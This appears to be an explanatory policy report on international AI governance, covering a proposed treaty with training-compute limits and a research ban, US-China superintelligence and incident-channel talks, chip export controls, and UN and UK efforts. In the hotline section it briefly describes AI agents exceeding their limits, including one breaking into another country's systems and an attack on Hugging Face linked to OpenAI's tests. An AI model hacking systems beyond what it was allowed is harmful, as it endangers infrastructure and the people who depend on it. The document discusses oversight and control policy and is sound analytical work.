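| Research | No work that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify |

The treaty's training limit, 10^24 FLOP, is a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times that much compute, so nobody could train it again under the treaty, though people could still use existing models that the coalition considered safe. Someone with 16 hidden H100s running at 40% of their top speed would need about five years to reach the limit, or six months with 160.

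The research ban is meant to stop that time from shrinking. If nobody is allowed to look for ways to train models with much less computing power, a small secret cluster stays relatively harmless. But a research ban is far harder to verify than a ban on data centres, because a mathematician can work on a training method in a notebook. It would also restrict a large part of ordinary computer science.

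Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions first. As a last resort, coalition members could sabotage or attack a dangerous project, even in a country that never joined. The treaty would need a penalty this serious if some countries still wanted the lead in AI above all. But a strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start the kind of war the treaty is supposed to make less likely. Coalition members might threaten such a strike but not dare to carry it out, and a country that guessed this would not be deterred.

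Scher and colleagues think their plan would work technically if countries adopted it now, but admit that countries lack the political will. The proposal makes most sense to someone who thinks superintelligence would very probably kill everyone. Someone who puts the risk at 1% might accept the chip register and reject almost everything else.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Official talks between the United States and China began badly. Presidents Biden and Xi approved them in 2023, but when delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A mismatch between the delegations may have contributed. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes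 that the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.

Later that year Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls this the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached. The Geneva channel ended with the change of American president.

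Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview helped revive the talks because its hacking abilities alarmed both governments. Xiao (2026) recounts in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue. After their September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was still unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

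Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, suggests that one reason to use the hotline could be an AI agent from one country breaking into systems in the other. Each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents, he says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The United States has no general federal reporting requirement of this kind. A government also can't use the hotline to explain an incident until the company that made the agent has traced the incident to it. OpenAI took eight days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to connect it to its own tests. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, the Chinese government might have suspected the American military during that time.

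US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has named uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists as possible topics for the US-China AI dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 10 November he said the United States also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither country would lose its lead by doing this, but each may hold back its best methods, because a good test of whether a model can hack a power grid can also help the model's developer improve that ability.

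Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent first said they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A single drone strike might fall under the first phrase but not the second. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that none of the governments' written statements mentions the agreement, so they don't settle which wording applies. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" for AI but gave no details.

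### Chips as leverage

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Bessent says the best chip China may now buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200, but that China has ordered few while it builds up its own industry. On 16 November the Commerce Department also tried to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to send the most advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

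Amodei wants both these controls and coordination with China on safety. Besides protecting the American lead, control over chips could give the United States something to offer in return for inspections. But the United States does not make that offer under the present controls. They apply to China however safely its companies behave, whereas Belfield's agreement would be open to any country with certified regulation.

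The offer also loses value as China learns to make its own chips. Bessent thinks China is "probably many years behind". Trump told reporters that if America doesn't sell China chips, "they'll make them themselves". He has also suggested that Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips could go to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the best. Washington may therefore soon have to choose between using the controls to keep its lead and trading them for verification.

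### Would China reciprocate?

American opponents of regulation often argue that China would accept an agreement and then cheat, or refuse one altogether. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, says that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. China has a reason to think so while it is behind, because freezing both countries' progress would preserve the American lead.

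China's position on nuclear weapons is similar. After Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin agreed in Shenzhen to discuss nuclear risks, the state-run Global Times argued in *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that three-way negotiations were "neither fair nor realistic" because China's arsenal was so much smaller. Beijing could make the same argument about chips. Its military also wants AI to make decisions faster than an adversary can, according to Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. That goal is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep humans involved.

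Chinese officials now talk about losing control of AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that Xi, in Shenzhen, called for China and the United States to work together so that AI "always remains under human control". Two years earlier, his negotiators had treated this danger as theoretical. Statements like this are easy to make, but a change in what leaders say in public can make it easier for their officials to negotiate.

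China's domestic rules are better evidence than its speeches because they burden Chinese companies. Since August 2023, companies that offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. American federal law has no equivalent. However, the Chinese rules deal largely with political content and exclude systems that companies develop but don't offer to the public. An official Chinese safety framework from September 2025 does discuss loss of control and help with weapons, but it isn't binding. Chinese companies also still publish the weights of some of the world's strongest open models.

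China has its own reasons to doubt the United States. The Geneva channel lapsed after an American election, and Trump has said publicly that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Chinese officials could reasonably question whether the next president would keep any promise Trump made.

The evidence suggests that China would reciprocate on measures that require little sacrifice, such as the incident channel or human control of nuclear weapons. Nobody has tested whether it would accept a more demanding one, since neither government has offered to limit its own training runs in exchange for limits on the other's. David Edelman, a former White House official, says in Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) that the talks rest on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. Verification is designed for countries that do not trust each other, and a joint trial in which each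 country let the other audit one data centre would show more about China's intentions than another summit.

### The United Nations, the summits and Britain

China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual dialogue among governments. The panel can assess evidence but can't inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, and the United States cast one of the votes against.

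The summits that began at Bletchley Park have come to focus less on extreme risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a declaration that China signed. All three endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, but it dealt mostly with spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary measures. Such summits can continue for years without countries discussing how to verify the number of chips each one has.

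AISI's tests give Britain more technical influence than its size would suggest. In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, but no such law has followed. Prime Minister Andy Burnham is now pressing for an AI accord at the G20, whose leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Trump and Xi are also due to meet there. Britain could supply neutral experts and ready-made tests for an agreement, but AISI examines American models largely because their developers let it do so voluntarily, and it has no right to demand access to a Chinese company's models.
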